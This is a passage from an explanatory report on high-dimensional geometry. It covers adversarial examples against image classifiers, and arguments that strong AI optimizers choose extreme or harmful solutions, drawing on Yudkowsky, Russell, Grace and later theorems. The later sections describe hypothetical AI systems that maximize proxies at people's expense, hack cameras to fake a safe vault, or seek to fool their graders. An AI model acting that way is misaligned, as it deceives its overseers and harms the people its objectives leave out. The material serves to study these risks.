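Image models show a similar gap between density and typicality. Glow, an image generator from 2018, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each stored as 3,072 numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues recount that the trained model gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Yet its samples never looked like house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

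Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the house-number images lay outside the model's typical set, so they built a test that flags a batch of images if its average log-density is too low or too high. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of batches from CIFAR-10.

The test failed when unfamiliar images had log-densities typical of the training images. A version of Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs, which include trucks, almost the same range of log-densities as faces, so the test could not separate them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical-set idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent coordinates, and had not yet worked in general for judging single examples. *Can Your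 Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges criticism of the typical-set explanation but reports good benchmark results for a related test that uses the slope of the log-density.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for high-density images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually adding a little new randomness at each step. Their method follows this process down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding randomness. If the data are Gaussian, this produces the highest-density image consistent with the partly cleaned one; otherwise, it does so only approximately. On CIFAR-10, they compared the method's outputs with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

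The high-density images looked nothing like normal samples. Switching off the randomness at high noise levels gave blank images, at moderate levels cartoon-like drawings, and at low levels blurry pictures. The same happened in models of faces, churches and everyday objects, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images with varying amounts of blur, density and compressed file size had a correlation of −0.97, so smaller files tended to have higher densities.

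Fine detail in an image is like tails in the flips of the biased coin. There are far more ways to have detail than to lack it, and each detailed image gets only a small share of the probability. A smooth image can have a higher probability density than any detailed one and still almost never appear. The lack of cartoons in the training data therefore doesn't prove the models wrong, just as the lack of plain grey samples doesn't make grey the wrong centre for the Gaussian.

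It doesn't prove that they are right, either. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) found that another type of image model gave very high densities to sketches and artistic renditions. Its training data contained too few of these images to establish what their densities should be. These densities also depend on the coordinates, which are usually pixel values. However, Karczewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that work with compressed codes instead of pixels, so the pattern isn't limited to one choice of coordinates.

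## Adversarial examples as a test of the geometry (2013 to 2026)

An adversarial example is an input with a very small change, found by search, that makes a classifier get it wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the change is often too small for people to notice. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the first demonstrations to two papers from 2013.

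A small random change to an image almost never makes a classifier err, but a search guided by the classifier's own scores quickly finds a change of the same size that does. Several researchers have used theorems about concentration of measure to argue that such errors are unavoidable. Because image data are easy to collect, others have been able to check whether the theorems' assumptions hold.

### Many small changes in the same direction

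Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results, and answers "bird" if the total is high enough. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If we move every number by a tiny amount ε in the direction its weight favours, the effects add up and the score moves by d × ε. If we instead choose each direction by tossing a coin, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by √d × ε. The first change therefore moves the score √d times as far, or about 388 times in this example.

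The arithmetic is the same as for the switchboard. Each pattern of ups and downs corresponds to a setting of 150,528 switches, and the aligned pattern corresponds to the setting with every switch on, which is √d standard deviations above the average.

Whether the aligned change fools the classifier depends on how much scores vary between images. Suppose the numbers vary independently from image to image with standard deviation σ, so the scores have standard deviation √d × σ. If we change every number by 1% of σ, a random change moves the score by about 0.01 standard deviations, while the aligned change moves it by 3.9 standard deviations. The aligned change can therefore move an image across the boundary from two standard deviations away, while a random change has a chance below 10⁻⁸⁶⁰⁰ of doing so. With only 100 numbers, the aligned change would move the score by 0.1 standard deviations.

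Real pixels are not independent. If all the pixel values rose and fell together and the score were their sum, the score would have a standard deviation of dσ, and the aligned change would move it by only 1% of that. A tiny change can have a large effect on the score only if the classifier relies on directions in which natural images vary little.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Many early explanations attributed adversarial examples to a flaw in the networks or their training. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proposed instead that the geometry of high-dimensional space could put almost every input close to an error, even when errors are very rare. The paper, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, tested this idea on artificial data. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with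 radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere the point was on.

After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search that moved along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network's boundary looked nearly perfect in a random two-dimensional slice, but in a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle.

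Like the secret switch pattern, these errors looked ordinary to anyone without the scores. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that nobody could recognize an adversarial example by a distinguishing feature in these data.

They also proved that if any classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This follows from the isoperimetric theorem, which implies that errors covering a given fraction of the sphere are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single round cap.

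For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Greater accuracy raises the limit slowly. To double it in 500 dimensions, the error rate must fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances were close to the limit wherever they could measure the error rate.

The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier is easy to describe, since it only has to measure the distance from the origin. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. Trained on 50 million points, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Trained on 1 million, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length.

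A random point is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the axis lengths largely cancel. The estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. A search can find the rare points where the errors add up. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it rewards good average performance. When the network started from a perfect boundary, further training improved its average score but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps.

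*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a robust classifier for the two spheres. The errors were therefore avoidable, even though high dimension made them hard to detect and put them close to almost every point.

### Theorems for any classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. If a classifier gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, such as 1%, concentration implies that at least half of the space is close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that almost all of the space is close to an error.

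Suppose, for example, that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the settings of a board of 10,000 switches. The errors are farthest from everything else if they are the settings with the most switches on, about 5,116 or more. A setting with 5,000 on is 116 flips from an error, or 1.2% of the board, and 99% of all settings are within about 230 flips. Flipping 116 switches at random would turn the setting with 5,000 on into an error less than once in 10³⁵ attempts.

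Shafahi and colleagues made an assumption about the data instead of the error rate. They treated images as points in a cube, with every number between 0 and 1, and assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some value U. If the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random member of that class is either already misclassified or within a straight-line distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

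1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to π by going back to the proof.

If U is 1, a change of length 2 is enough for all but about three images in ten million. This is tiny compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is 388 long for the photograph above.

But U can be enormous. If each number stays within half of its range across a class, the class fits into a box with 2⁻ᵈ of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2ᵈ. The theorem then guarantees nothing until πε² is roughly as large as d × ln 2. This means changing each number by about 0.47 of its full range, which can turn one picture into another.

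Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not always make images easier to attack. They enlarged handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images, by copying each pixel into a square block. This multiplies the dimension without adding independent features, and they proved that the smallest change per pixel that can defeat every classifier stays the same.

Shafahi and colleagues compared images of digits, enlarged to 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Because the dimensions are almost equal, the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the photographs' greater complexity.

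### How concentrated real images are

Gilmer and colleagues had already found that an ordinary network's errors on MNIST were much closer to typical images than the geometry required. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. The network got only 0.7% of the digits wrong, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3.

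Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general way to measure concentration in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within a small change of it. A classifier that made mistakes only in that region would be about as robust as the data allow.

On CIFAR-10, one region contained 14% of the images, and expanding it to include every image within reach raised the share to 29%. An image was within reach if each colour value had to change by no more than 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Attacks under the same limit had succeeded on 53% of images against a 2018 network trained to resist them. On MNIST, with a larger limit, the figures were closer, at 8% for the expanded region and 11% for the network.

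In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among regions with a single flat boundary and found some that grew much less. On CIFAR-10, a region with 5.2% of the images grew to only 6.3%, compared with 18% under the earlier method. On MNIST, 1.25% grew to 1.75%, so the close match from 2019 had come from the earlier search method. On artificial bell-curve data, the new method gave 84.18%, close to the exact answer of 84.13%.

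The set of images a classifier gets wrong may grow only slightly when small changes to the images are allowed. Suppose a classifier gets exactly the brightest 5% of images wrong. Changing each pixel value by up to 3% of its range changes an image's average brightness by at most 3% of the range, so only images already near the cutoff can become errors.

Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these benchmarks. Their result rules out concentration as a barrier, but it does not show that training can produce a classifier whose errors fall in such a region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that these measurements leave out the images' labels and so misjudge how robust a realistic classifier could be. A real classifier's mistakes presumably cluster on images that are hard to label, which may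 be much closer to other images than the brightest ones are.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019. According to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, they argued that images contain faint patterns that help predict the right category but that people do not notice. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the features people use, so an attacker can change the faint patterns and leave the visible ones alone.

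The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) came from training a network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. For instance, a photograph of a bird might be altered until a classifier called it a bicycle, then labelled "bicycle". The labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about bicycles. If different networks learn the same features, that would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others.

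This explanation fits well with the aligned calculation. It suggests that networks rely on directions in which images vary little because those directions carry faint but useful patterns, and the calculation shows how small changes along many of these directions add up.

However, learned features cannot be the whole cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses geometry to show that image networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, have adversarial examples.

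Adversarial changes to images can also affect people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo searched for changes that would fool networks already trained to resist attacks. The changes had a length of up to 30, while two ordinary photographs of the same size typically differ by about 130. The same changes altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people.

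### Raising the resolution

Digits and photographs differ in both pixel count and content, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. To separate them, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) shrank three sets of high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The sets contained vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, covering four designs with and without defences.

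They first estimated how much of the cube each class fills by fitting a box around its images at sizes from 32 by 32 to 96 by 96. The average class filled at most about e^(−0.8d) of the volume, and the share shrank faster than exponentially as d grew. For classes that small, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees errors only for changes of about half the full range or more. The volume estimates are rough because most classes had only 300 to 1,100 images, and the researchers expanded every class to at least 30,000 with rotations, crops and other edits.

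The theorem therefore predicts nothing useful about these images, but higher resolution still made the networks easier to fool. The table shows the typical change to each number in an image, as a share of that number's range, needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Fall in the mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
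| Vegetable seeds | 2.6% | 0.66% | 15-fold |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.75% | 6-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.84% | 0.18% | over 20-fold |

All three results in the last column lie between two extremes. If the extra pixels were only copies, as in the enlarged digits, the mean squared change would not fall. If the total length of the change stayed fixed, as it would for classes spread evenly over the cube, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold, because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers.

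One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 by 224, so its network always had the same number of inputs. It also became easier to fool at higher resolution, so the effect does not require a network with more inputs. On the seed photographs without a defence, the mean squared change that fooled it fell tenfold.

The researchers also tested attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. They proved that, for classes with bounded density, the extra change needed to choose the answer becomes negligible as the dimension grows. In practice, these attacks needed on average about two to four times the mean squared change of attacks that accept any wrong answer. This ratio fell as resolution increased for pictures of seeds and food, but for AI-generated pictures it was slightly higher at the largest size than at the smallest.

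Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the structure of the images, or from the design of the networks. Larger images give an attacker more pixel values to change, but they also contain real extra detail, which gives a network more faint patterns to learn.

Geometry explains why a classifier can pass millions of random tests and still fail under a small, directed search, but not why trained networks are so sensitive in the directions that search finds. Measurements so far give little support to the claim that concentration of the data makes this sensitivity unavoidable.

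## The argument that strong AI optimizers pick strange solutions (2015 to 2026)

Searching for a plan that scores well is like searching for an image that fools a classifier. In both cases, a program looks through far more options than its designers could test, guided by an objective that may be wrong in places. According to the argument about AI optimizers, the highest-scoring plan will therefore usually be strange, and strange plans are dangerous.

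### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky calls the problem edge instantiation. A designer writes an objective that seems to reward the intended outcome, but its maximum is a very unnatural version of that outcome, or something else entirely. Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothesis and has no theorem to support it.

Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces began as a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. A system could learn this goal from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. A face a thousandth as wide needs about a billionth of the material, so the same material makes about a billion times as many faces.

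Yudkowsky thinks the ambiguity of the word "smile" is the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is that a machine that maximizes the number of smiling faces always picks from the same end of the range of things that count as one. A machine that picked at random from that range might or might not surprise us.

Designers might respond by setting a more modest goal. Yudkowsky tests this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace. If the score rises with the amount of water, the AI does better with 4,000 buckets than with four. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the water. If they set the score to 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, extra water no longer raises the score, but the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to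 99.99% by repeatedly refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

The same thing can happen on the switchboard when all settings with at least 30 switches on tie for the top score. Suppose each "on" switch has a 10% chance of failing overnight, and the AI maximizes the chance that at least 30 are still on in the morning. The chance of falling short is about four in a billion with 50 switches on and about six in 10⁴⁸ with all 100 on. This improvement has no practical value to the owner, but it breaks the tie and makes the all-on setting, which also blows the fuse, the only optimum.

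We could instead build a system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. It would accept turning on either 50 switches or all 100, so some other part of its reasoning has to choose between them. Yudkowsky's example is a part that reduces disk use. It might well choose the all-on setting, because "all on" takes less space to store than a list of 50 switches.

Yudkowsky therefore expects simple patches to fail. He lists three possible solutions: an objective that covers everything people care about, a system that limits its optimization at every stage, and a system that avoids large effects of any kind. In 2016, he considered each of these an unsolved problem.

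### Variables left out of the objective

The remark that Yudkowsky credits to Russell is about systems whose objective depends on only some of their variables. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. For example, an AI that maximizes human safety might reduce human freedom to nothing.

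Leaving a variable out of the objective isn't enough to push it to an extreme. When we added 50 switches that had no effect on the score, about half of them were on in the highest-scoring setting. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it trades off against something in the objective.

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 100 units among ten public services, but its objective covers only eight of them. The score is the sum of the square roots of those eight amounts, so each extra unit for a service adds less than the one before. The best division gives 12.5 units to each of the eight and nothing to the other two. If we divided the budget at random, the two omitted services would together get 20 units on average, and less than one unit only about 0.3% of the time. The optimizer gives moderate amounts to the eight services in the objective but cuts the omitted ones to zero, because moving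 any unit from them to the other eight raises the score.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's remark is not obviously true. If the AI pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, the others will probably become unusual too. But if those variables only need plausible values, the others may not become unusual. For example, if each of the eight services only needs 5 units, 60 units are left over, and dividing them randomly among all ten would give each omitted service about 6.

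*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that omitted variables are only likely to go to extremes if the AI knows its environment perfectly, which it won't in practice. An AI that isn't sure whether the eight services depend on the other two has a reason to keep funding those two. But this caution protects the omitted services only to the extent that they might help the other eight, and uncertainty can also make the AI's choices more extreme. The AI turned on all 100 switches because some might fail overnight, and an uncertain budget planner might similarly spend the spare 60 units on insurance for its eight services.

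Russell's remark is therefore reliable when variables share a limited resource and the objective always rewards more of the variables it includes. Later theorems on omitted attributes state such conditions exactly.

### A target of .499 or .501

*Optimization Amplifies* describes how selection can make unlikely outcomes likely. In its bell-curve example, a single draw almost never exceeds 4, but the best of a thousand draws does so about 3% of the time, the best of 100,000 about 96% of the time, and the best of a million practically always.

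The post's other example shows how selection magnifies a small change to the objective. Suppose we draw numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from .499. The top end has a slight advantage, because 1 is .501 away and 0 is only .499 away. If we move the reference point to .501, the bottom end has the advantage instead. In either case, with N draws, the chance that we keep a number from the disfavoured end is ½ × 0.998ᴺ.

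| Draws | Chance of keeping the largest number, target .499 | Chance of keeping the largest number, target .501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | one in a billion |

The target hardly matters with ten draws, but with 10,000, moving it by 0.002 almost always reverses the result. Garrabrant concludes that people who work on strong optimizers need a mathematician's precision even to be approximately right, though he doesn't demand certainty that an AI system is safe.

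However, a number's scores under the two targets never differ by more than 0.002. Someone who wanted the number farthest from .501 but got the one farthest from .499 would lose only about 0.4% of the best possible score. The winning number's position changes completely, but this does harm only if somebody cares about position for a reason other than the score.

The post also discusses 82,000, the smallest number above 1 that is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody has proved whether any number above 1 has this property in base 6 as well, but a rough probability estimate suggests that this is extremely unlikely. Garrabrant would rather bet the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of the world being destroyed. A reader objected that this example undermines the post, because no superintelligence could change whether the number exists. The objection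 is fair. Selection can make a rare property common if the property varies between options and the score favours it, but it can't make an unlikely mathematical claim true.

### From a high score to a bad outcome

Geometry gives good support to the claim that the best plan has an unusual score. The main exception is an objective that scores many plans equally, but a little uncertainty can break those ties, as the overnight failures showed.

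The claim that the best plan is also strange in other ways requires its other features to correlate with its score. Suppose a feature and the score are jointly normal, and we keep the highest-scoring of a million draws. Using the earlier formula for how far selection moves a feature, the chance that the feature is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean is about 0.02% if its correlation with the score is 0.1, 4% if it is 0.5, and nearly 80% if it is 0.9. With no correlation, the chance is 0.003%, the same as for a single random draw.

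Yudkowsky and Russell have reason to expect correlations because almost everything people care about uses space, materials, energy or time. An AI that pursues one goal on a large enough scale will compete with people's other goals for these resources. This is an empirical claim, and its strength depends on the scale of the goal. For example, an AI that sorts a list faster than anyone expected doesn't deprive anyone of resources.

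To conclude that strange solutions will be harmful, Yudkowsky also relies on the complexity of human values and the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system can be highly capable while pursuing almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't lead it to what its designers meant. Without these premises, a strange solution could just as easily be welcome. An engineer who asks for the lightest bridge that will carry the traffic may get a shape nobody has seen before. If the specification covers everything that matters, the result is a better bridge.

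### Why generated faces have noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. He had argued that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical. Yet machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Although she once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, nearly all of them look normal.

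Grace thinks a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She thinks a system that learns from many examples makes small errors instead.

The budget for public services shows why this could matter. Suppose all ten services should count equally, but the AI gives two of them too little weight. The last two columns compare the result with an equal division, using two definitions of true value. One is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, so services can partly replace one another. The other is the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts, so every service is essential.

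| Weight on the two services | Units each of them gets | Value kept if services can replace each other | Value kept if every service is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 92% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 89% | 0% |

If every service is essential, leaving two out of the AI's objective destroys all the value, while underweighting them by 10% destroys almost none. Underweighting does so little harm because of the square roots in the objective. If every extra unit added as much as the last, the AI would give nothing to a service with even slightly too little weight, so a 1% error would be as bad as leaving the service out.

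The usual reply to Grace is that a face generator samples rather than maximizes. It learns to produce the kinds of faces in its training data, so its output is meant to be typical. Searching for the image that a face-recognizing network rates most highly generally produces something that doesn't look like a face. Sampling also can't take us beyond the examples we have, and nobody can supply superhuman plans to imitate, so a system meant to outperform people has to search for high scores in some way.

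Grace's defenders answer that her comparison is about what networks learn. Yudkowsky's example left out a component, and networks trained on faces don't leave components out. They add that a face generator still produces an ordinary face when given its most probable random input. But that maximizes the probability of the input, not a rating of the face, and which input is most probable depends on the choice of coordinates. When Karczewski and colleagues searched for images with high probability density, they found cartoons and blurs.

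These positions are compatible, because a network can learn that faces have noses and still give its highest rating to an image that isn't a face. Grace's evidence counts strongly against the idea that learned objectives will have obvious omissions, but we can learn little from it about where their maxima are.

She also argues that small differences in values needn't be catastrophic, because people already differ from one another, and the same person might reach different conclusions if they reflected twice. The argument for doom leaves open how small the differences must be. Her critics accept this if the errors are small for every outcome, but they worry about objectives that are nearly perfect on ordinary cases and badly wrong on a few. For example, if an AI learns to guard a vault from camera pictures that people have approved, its objective may give the highest score both to a safe vault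 and to hacked cameras that show one. People with different values would all object to the second outcome if they knew about it, so ordinary disagreements between people are a poor guide to this kind of error.

### Agents that consider only a few plans

Grace also doubts that useful AI systems have to be maximizers. She imagines one that consists of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find new and strange ways of doing so, because its behaviour doesn't come from a process that maximizes tidiness. If maximizers tend to cause unpleasant surprises, buyers have a reason to prefer something weaker. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

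Her critics reply that this works only for easy goals. A system that reliably does something nobody has managed before must, almost by definition, find a new route, and they expect most new routes to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. The first part of this reply is convincing, but it shows only that people wouldn't have thought of the route. Whether most such routes are harmful is a separate question, and the answer depends on the goal.

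A more radical objection is that even good planners don't search all possible plans for the one they would rate highest. A person thinks of a few plans, judges them, and picks the best. The number of plans considered matters a great deal when those judgments can be wrong. Suppose one plan in a million is bad but would mistakenly get the top rating. Someone who considers ten random plans will come across such a plan about once in 100,000 attempts. If they consider ten million random plans, the one they rate highest will be a bad plan of this kind more than 99.99% of the time, and if they search every plan, it always will be.

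On this view, designers create the problem when they train one part of a system to propose plans that get the highest possible grades from another part. The first part is then like a child who wants his mother to believe he is working hard, and who therefore gains if he can deceive her. A child who wants to work hard gains nothing by fooling her. He still makes and judges plans, but his goal is to work hard, not to get high grades for his plans.

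The second child might also make mistakes, such as reading about brain surgery as a cure for distraction and asking a friend to operate on him. Supporters of the objection accept this but point out that he isn't looking for plans that exploit his own errors, while a search over all plans finds such errors whenever they raise a plan's rating.

Yudkowsky's point about stages is a better reply. A system can be moderate overall and still contain one part that maximizes something, as with the part that saved disk space. The objection shows that a capable agent doesn't have to search for its highest-rated plan, which undermines any claim that strange solutions are inevitable, but it doesn't show that companies will build such agents or that their designers could tell if one part was maximizing something.

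### Training on human examples

Other critics start from the way companies train AI systems now. A language model learns mostly by predicting human writing, then goes through a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. These critics argue that such training shapes what a model does without making the training objective the model's goal. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, but nobody sits in a dark room to make those predictions more accurate. Similarly, a model can predict text well without tending to make text more predictable.

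The same critics reject a picture that Yudkowsky has used, in which possible minds fill a huge space and all humans occupy one tiny corner of it. In this report's terms, they think a uniform distribution over possible minds is the wrong baseline. High-dimensional data usually lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions. If developers have only a few workable training methods and mostly use human text, the minds they produce will also occupy a small region, perhaps near the human corner.

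This is a good objection to the claim that a trained system is like a random draw from all possible minds, but it is less effective against the argument about maxima. If a system's options vary in only 40 independent ways, and its score is linear on a 40-dimensional sphere, the optimum is still 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.04% of random options score more than half the maximum. A smaller dimension makes the best option less rare but does not make it typical.

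The starting point may also stop mattering once a search is strong enough. Flipping one switch at a time reaches the all-on setting from any random start, however typical. So whether training on human text keeps an AI's plans ordinary depends on how much optimization follows, both in later training and during use.

### Selection and control

AI theorists also distinguish selection from control. A selector can try an option, record its score, and go back to try another. Best-of-n is pure selection. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, acts within a single course of events and can't undo what it has done. A thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off without comparing options.

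The results about the best of many options therefore apply directly only to selection. A good controller can reach an unlikely outcome, such as a room that stays at 20 degrees through a cold night, by making many small corrections. It never has to find an extreme plan, and it can respond to unexpected events. An AI that works this way might achieve difficult goals without committing to a strange solution.

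But controllers can also involve selection. Engineers select a controller's design, and a controller that plans ahead selects among possible plans before it acts. Because it chooses by predicted score, it tends to favor plans whose scores are overestimated. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the predicted score of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best prediction will look about 4.9 points better than it is. Frequent correction can limit the damage when mistakes are visible and reversible, but it doesn't help after an irreversible failure.

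### The best option a system can reach

Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, distinguishes the best option a system visited in a given run, the best it could have reached with its tools and budget, and the best that exists. The difference in score between the first and second measures how badly the system searched within its reach. The difference between the second and third measures how much it lost because better options were out of reach. The two add up to the system's total shortfall.

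The edge instantiation argument is about the best option that exists, but an AI acts on the best option it has found. An AI that improves familiar plans a little at a time may never reach unfamiliar ones. Shu also notes that more computing time makes no difference once a search is trapped.

Shu tested seven search methods on 270 artificial problems, giving each method 45 steps per run. Each problem had only 101 options, so the true optimum could be found by checking them all. The three methods that stayed in their starting region reached the region containing the true optimum in 21% of runs. A method that left its region whenever it stopped improving reached it in 94% of runs and found the exact optimum in 93%.

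Random sampling from all 101 options also did well, finding the right part of the landscape in 99% of runs and the exact optimum in 37%, about the rate expected by chance for 45 draws. It would be useless on the switchboard, which has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. These problems are too small to show what a real AI system can reach, but they show that search methods with the same objective and budget can reach very different solutions.

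The outcomes a system can reach may also change as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky describes an AI that has learned to value human smiles and at first can produce them only by making people happy, so it seems to be working as intended. Once it is more capable, it can make tiny artificial smiles instead, and its behaviour changes although its objective hasn't. If this is right, tests on a weak system reveal little about a stronger one.

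### Evidence that would decide the dispute

The most direct test would hold the objective fixed and vary the strength of the search. Researchers would choose some features in advance, measure them in ordinary solutions, and then gradually increase the selection pressure. People who didn't know the scores would rate separately how strange and how good each solution was. Edge instantiation predicts that past some point, the score keeps rising while solutions become stranger and worse, and that patching the objective mostly produces different strange solutions. If Grace is right, objectives learned from enough examples should still lead to good solutions under strong search, and more data should make them more reliable.

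Researchers could test whether agents look for ways to fool their graders by giving an agent an easy way to earn a high grade without doing the task. An agent trying to do the task should ignore or report this shortcut, while one trying to get a high grade should use it. The test is most informative when the agent can't tell that anyone is checking and researchers repeat it with more capable agents trained in the same way.

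If the argument from present training methods is right, a model's solutions will stay close to human ones unless later training rewards departures from them. Comparing a model's solutions on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning would show how much that training changes them and in which features. Small problems with a known optimum are useful for studying whether a search can reach the optimum, provided that researchers gradually make the problems larger and record where each search ends.

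Yudkowsky's warning about weak systems makes a negative result hard to interpret. If strong selection on today's systems produced only ordinary, useful solutions, he could say that the systems were not yet capable enough. That may be true, but the same reply could excuse any number of failed predictions. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how much optimization, on which objectives, should produce strange solutions.

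## What agreement on ordinary cases says about the best case (2020 to 2026)

Designers can check a proxy only on options they can sample or think of. On the switchboard with a fuse, the number of "on" switches is the right score for all but about one setting in seven billion, yet the setting with the highest count blows the fuse. Since 2020, several researchers have proved theorems about when agreement on ordinary options extends to the best one. Whether it does depends on the kind of errors in the proxy and on how hard the optimizer searches.

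### Leaving out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark about unconstrained variables into a theorem. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI maximizes a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes.

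The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0.

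| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value climbs to its maximum of 20 and then falls below its starting level. The proxy is a good guide at first because revenue and engagement are scarce, so raising them uses few resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that any improvement in the proxy close to the starting point also improves the true value, provided the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource and the AI wastes nothing.

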